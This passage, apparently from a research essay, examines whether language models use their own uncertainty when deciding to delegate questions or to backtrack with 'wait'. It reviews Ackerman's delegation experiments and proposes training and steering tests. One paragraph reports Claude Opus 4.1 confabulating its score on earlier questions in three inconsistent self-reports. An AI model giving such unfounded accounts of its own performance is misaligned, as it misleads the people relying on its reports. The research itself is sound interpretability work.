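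Each model first took a baseline test. It then saw 50 other questions with its own answers, and was told whether the teammate had got each one right, but not whether it had itself. Finally, it decided question by question whether to answer or delegate. The questions tested either obscure facts or graduate-level science, in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Ackerman measured whether models delegated the questions they had got wrong at baseline. He controlled for subject, length, human difficulty ratings where available and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

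Many models delegated more often on questions they had answered wrong. After the controls, this correlation was never above 0.3 for any of 17 models on any of four question sets, and few models showed the effect on all four. Baseline uncertainty over the answer options predicted delegation better. In the best model, its correlation with the decision was almost 0.5, so it accounted for about a quarter of the variation that the controls left unexplained. Newer models generally did better.

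The models also relied heavily on surface cues. Almost 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat both the model and the teammate working alone.

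Ackerman seems to have good reason to avoid self-reports. When he let Claude Opus 4.1 explain its decisions, its responses variously put its score on the opening questions at 22%, 64% and 36%, though it had no information about that score. When he asked models directly how confident they were, their ratings followed surface cues more closely than their decisions to delegate did, and in most cases followed baseline uncertainty less closely.

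He also checked for response competition. In the main game, a model could answer or delegate with its next token, so having a strong candidate answer might make it less likely to delegate. In another version, the model first chose only whether to answer. If it chose to answer, it then saw the question again. The effect was smaller in this version but generally remained.

His game is a good model for further experiments, but it does not answer the question about "wait". Its controls for difficulty are imperfect, and the invented example above shows how much an imperfect control can miss. Its decisions are about whole questions, not points within a solution. The method also works poorly for reasoning models, because they tend to be almost certain of one option after a long trace, so there is little variation in uncertainty to study.

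A second game tested whether models can anticipate their own answers. Ackerman told them that an earlier answer, which he didn't show them, had been wrong, and asked for a different one. In the comparison condition, he told them only that their response had been lost. Three OpenAI models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, and random guessing, picking implausible options or added noise couldn't explain the difference. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. A reasoning model doesn't need this ability to backtrack, because its earlier answer is in the trace.

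*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) tests transfer between responses more directly. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on decisions to answer or delegate, with no other labels. Afterwards the model's stated confidence matched its uncertainty over answer options more closely, although it hadn't practised stating confidence. We would expect this if delegating and stating confidence draw on a shared signal. A comparable test for backtracking would be to train a model to delegate and check whether its "waits" then follow its uncertainty more closely.

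### Rewarding the word without the timing

None of these experiments directly tests premise 4, that the signal came to cause backtracking because it predicts success. For that, researchers would have to change the training. They could start from two copies of a base model that occasionally writes "wait", and reward both for getting the first answer proposal right, so that their mathematics improves at a similar rate. One copy would also earn a reward when its final answer is right. The other would earn it for writing "wait" after its proposals about as often as the first copy does, wherever the word falls and whatever the final answer. (Without a target rate, it would probably learn to write nothing else.)

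The experiment measures how strongly the use of "wait" depends on confidence among attempts at the same problem, before and after training. If rewarding right answers creates this link, it should grow only in the copy whose checks can earn a reward by correcting something. If it grows equally in both copies, rewarding correctness did not cause the growth. If the link is present before training and neither run changes it, it more likely comes from imitating human hesitation. The habit explanation predicts no link in either copy.

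Hwang and colleagues compared two models trained by imitation on different amounts of text, so their results can't isolate the effect of reward.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Own uncertainty | Cues in the text | Habit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated attempts at one problem | More backtracking at less confident points | Link disappears after controlling for a second reader's judgment | No link once wording and position match |
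| Another model's uncertainty | Each model's own uncertainty predicts best | Both models' uncertainty predicts equally well | Neither predicts |
| Same text, steered signal | "Wait" changes | No change | No change |
| Signal moved within its natural range | A clear change | No change | No change |
| Wording altered, correctness fixed | "Wait" follows what is awkward for this model, if fluency is the signal | "Wait" follows what is awkward for any reader | Only stock phrases matter |
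| Errors in familiar and awkward wording | "Wait" follows errors, awkwardness or both, and differs between models | "Wait" follows visible errors, equally across models | Errors make no difference |
| New subject or new response | The link with confidence carries over | It carries over only where the same cues occur | "Wait" carries over without the link |
| Reward for the word without the timing | The link grows only when right answers earn the reward | "Wait" comes to follow cues, not confidence | No link in either copy |

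The most decisive pair of experiments would be repeated attempts at one problem and an intervention that keeps the signal within its natural range. Repeated attempts show how a model behaves without interference, but the text differs between attempts. The intervention keeps the text identical, but it might make the model do something it wouldn't otherwise do. If backtracking rose by a similar amount at low confidence in both experiments, it would be hard to explain by difficulty cues or habit. Testing premise 4 would still require the training experiment.

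If confidence instead predicts backtracking across attempts but changing the confidence signal has no effect, then either the signal would be a by-product of whatever does trigger "wait", or the researchers would have found the wrong direction in the activations. If changing the signal affects backtracking but confidence doesn't predict it across attempts, that would mean the signal can make a model backtrack but ordinarily doesn't.

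A small effect in both tests is perhaps the most likely outcome. For example, if half of all proposals are low-confidence, and the model backtracks after 55% of those and 40% of the rest, its overall rate is 47.5%. If every proposal were high-confidence, the rate would be 40%. Low confidence would therefore account for about one in six backtracks, and the rest would need a different explanation.
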